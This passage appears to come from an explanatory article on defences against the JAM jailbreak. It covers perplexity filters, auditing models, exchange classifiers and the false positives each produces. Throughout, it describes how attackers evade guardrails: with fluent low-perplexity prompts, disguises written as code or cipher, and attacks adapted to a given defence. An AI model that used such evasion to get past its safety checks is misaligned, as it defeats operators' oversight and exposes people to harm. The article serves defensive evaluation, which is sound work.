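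A perplexity limit of 500 would have stopped GCG's prompts, which averaged about 1,520, but let through JAM's, which averaged between 115 and 151 depending on the target model. Prompts from ICA, PAIR and CipherChat averaged about 40. The researchers deliberately designed JAM so that most of the odd text would appear in the answer, not the prompt.

The JAM study measured the perplexity of the prompts with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but doesn't specify which model supplied the probabilities for the output filter. Perplexity depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the text, so a threshold of 500 could be lenient with one model and strict with another.

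The filter might also block harmless answers that contain code or tables, though Jin and colleagues report no test of this. In a column of four-digit measurements, each entry could be almost any of 10,000 numbers, so a scoring model might give it a probability near 1/10,000. A model trained mainly on prose would also assign low probabilities to the invented variable names and dense punctuation in code. A model trained on a lot of code would assign them higher probabilities, but the measurements would still be hard to predict.

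Earlier work with prompts gives some idea of how often filters might flag harmless answers. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity filters that caught practically all of GCG's prompts but also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. The researchers called that loss untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts on to other checks instead of dropping them. An operator could treat flagged answers the same way.

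### Restoring the text before judging it

The second new filter gives the answer to another language model, Llama-2-7B, which removes the added characters and judges the restored text. The filter blocks the answer only if the restored text is harmful. For the invented threatening letter, removing the characters would bring the harm score back to 0.82.

Using a second model to restore and audit answers is in principle more precise than a perplexity limit, because a harmless table would pass however improbable its numbers were. It also takes more computation, since the second model has to process every answer. The auditing model can't restore an answer until it has enough of the text, which is awkward for applications that display text as the chatbot writes it.

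### False positives and adaptive attackers

Both filters cut JAM's success rate to 0% in every category, at both severity levels, on all four models. Jin and colleagues ran the filters five times. At its undefended rates, JAM would have succeeded about 2,300 times in five runs of 160 questions on four models, so neither filter seems to have missed anything.

A filter that blocked every answer would also have scored 0%. The results table gives no false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell how close the two filters came to blocking everything.

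The auditing model's perfect record is particularly surprising because it was a small, general-purpose model. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested purpose-built guardrails on five public sets of chatbot answers. The best averaged an F1 score of 78.8%, a measure that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. JAMBench's answers were probably easier to classify, since the questions were so blatant. Still, a model that misses nothing may be flagging far too many harmless answers, and a test on a few hundred of them would have shown whether this one was.

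The tests also left out attackers who adapt to the defence. Jin and colleagues built both filters around JAM's known answer format and tested them only against the unchanged attack. An attacker who knew about the perplexity limit could look for a disguise made of fluent text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen prompts, tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, because the attacks were fluent and their perplexity was no higher than that of normal prompts.

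Adapting an attack to a defence isn't always easy. When Jain and colleagues changed GCG to aim for low perplexity as well as a successful jailbreak, its success rate soon fell below that of harmful questions with no jailbreak. But this was a limitation of one automated search method, and the fluent attacks in the later audit didn't share it.

Testing a defence only against a fixed attack can overstate how well it works. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a related threat, malicious instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves, such as an email. The researchers tested eight defences against three automated attacks, first with attacks developed on an undefended model and then with attacks adapted to each defence. The adapted attacks did at least as well as the originals in 16 of the 24 combinations. One defence, similar to auditing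 an answer, had the model check the retrieved text and its own response for signs of an attack. Adaptation raised one attack's success rate against this defence from 21% to 66%.

In the other eight combinations, the adapted attack did worse, perhaps because the defended model gave the automated search poor feedback. JAM's two filters might therefore work better than expected against an adaptive attacker, but the published zeros aren't evidence either way.

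### Filters that react to form

A disguise can also make harmful text easier to detect. In a March 2026 study, Choi and colleagues disguised harmful requests with several jailbreak methods, including CipherChat. Some guardrails, among them Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, flagged certain disguised requests more often than the plain originals. Many of the originals used technical language from finance, medicine or law. The researchers suggest that these guardrails missed the harm in the specialised language but reacted to the odd form the jailbreak added.

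Blocking texts because of their form would help an operator only if harmless texts rarely had the same form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, found that Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests both in plain language and in the form of code. But it also blocked 61% of harmless requests in the form of code, up from 10% in plain language. A test with only harmful requests would have suggested that the disguise had no effect on the filter.

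A perplexity filter is designed to flag text that is hard to predict, whatever the text means. So it can catch JAM, but it can't distinguish a disguised threat from harmless text that looks strange.

### The price of decoding first

The July 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to measure the drawbacks of decoding a text before screening it. They used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and screened requests rather than answers. Their attacks disguised harmful requests in eleven ways, some as text and some as images. Before the guardrail judged a request, the target model transcribed any image and restated the request in plain language. Another version of the defence screened the request both before and after decoding, and blocked it if either version was flagged.

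JAM tested 30 configurations, combining five guardrails, two target models and three set-ups. It counted a harmful request as successful if any of the eleven disguises worked. No configuration kept attack success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of benign requests. The table shows two of the guardrails on one target model, Qwen2.5-VL. Each cell gives attack success followed by the share of benign requests refused.

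| Guardrail | Guardrail alone | Decoding first | Screening both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% / 48% | 68% / 62% | 43% / 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% / 29% | 78% / 33% | 49% / 36% |

Llama Guard 3 was less effective when it screened only the decoded answers. It was good at catching attacks written as code, and decoding them into short plain statements removed the code that had triggered it. Screening both the original and decoded answers fixed this, which suggests that operators who decode answers should keep checking the originals.

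These refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary use. The benign requests came from a test set of deliberately borderline cases, and with no guardrail, Qwen2.5-VL refused 26% of them and the other target model refused 60%. Both were fairly small open models, and the study did not include a filter on the answers. JAM's disguise is also simpler to undo than many of the eleven, because removing the added characters recovers the original words, whereas restating a request can lose details. The results are a reason to measure the false positives of JAM's second countermeasure, but they can't be used to predict how many it would have.

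The study also shows why stopping a single attack is weak evidence that a defence works. With the best guardrail alone, the eleven disguises succeeded only 17% to 20% of the time on average, but an attacker who could pick the best disguise for each request succeeded with 66% of requests on one model and 82% on the other. Jin and colleagues tested their filters against only one disguise.

### Judging the answer together with the question

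Anthropic took a different approach with its Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails trained on synthetic examples that follow written rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version built after attackers found ways around the old one.

The old version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The second judged the answer alone, so it could miss a disguise whose meaning depended on the prompt. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a guardrail that judges a model's answer together with the conversation that prompted it. It first assesses the prompt. Then, as the model writes, it assesses each new batch of text in the context of everything before it and can stop the answer partway through.

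A reader can understand JAM's disguised answers without seeing the question, by ignoring the extra characters. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguises can be understood from the answer alone. An output filter that handled strange formatting better could therefore catch JAM without seeing the prompt. Seeing the prompt should still help, because it contains the harmful question in ordinary language and the instructions for disguising the answer.

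Anthropic compared the systems by having people try to break them with a single strategy that worked across eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. The threshold for detail was half the score of a model without safeguards. They later tested two systems that used less computing power. The table shows how much computing power each system used relative to the old version and the share of live traffic it refused.

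| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The rate of vulnerabilities fell by about half, from one per 53,000 queries in the old version to one per 113,000 in the exchange classifier. But the counts are small, and if the two systems had been equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have shown two or fewer vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. It also used a larger model to check answers, so some of the improvement may have come from size rather than context. The most serious attacks also took longer against the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the old version got answers to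 all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while the only attack to do so on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The larger model made the exchange classifier use 50% more compute. The researchers reduced this with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, so many false alarms are acceptable there. Jain and colleagues similarly advised sending flagged prompts to another check.

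The final system replaced the first stage with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the internal activations the protected model already computes as it writes. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic tested the final system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original system from 2025. The improvement over the version in the table was smaller, from 0.073% to 0.05%, and the exchange classifier and the cascade both flagged fewer. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate could be lower.

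Such low rates may be hard to match on JAMBench's categories. The tests covered only classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask a chatbot about. Violence, sex and self-harm come up in fiction, news and requests for support, so a filter for them could wrongly block many more harmless texts.

The protection was also incomplete on weapons. Expert testers using automated tools found attacks on the cascade that worked across questions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) that attackers could still evade Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

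### How much ability a disguise costs

A disguise can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

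If JAM caused a similar loss, it would be more likely that some of its successes contained useless instructions. But the figures for the two attacks differ too much for either to be used as an estimate for JAM.

The loss also shrinks as models improve. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models, including 19 that used ciphers on both inputs and outputs. Averaged over five science benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall. The researchers recommend that when developers argue that a frontier model is safe to release, they not count on jailbreaks making it much less capable.
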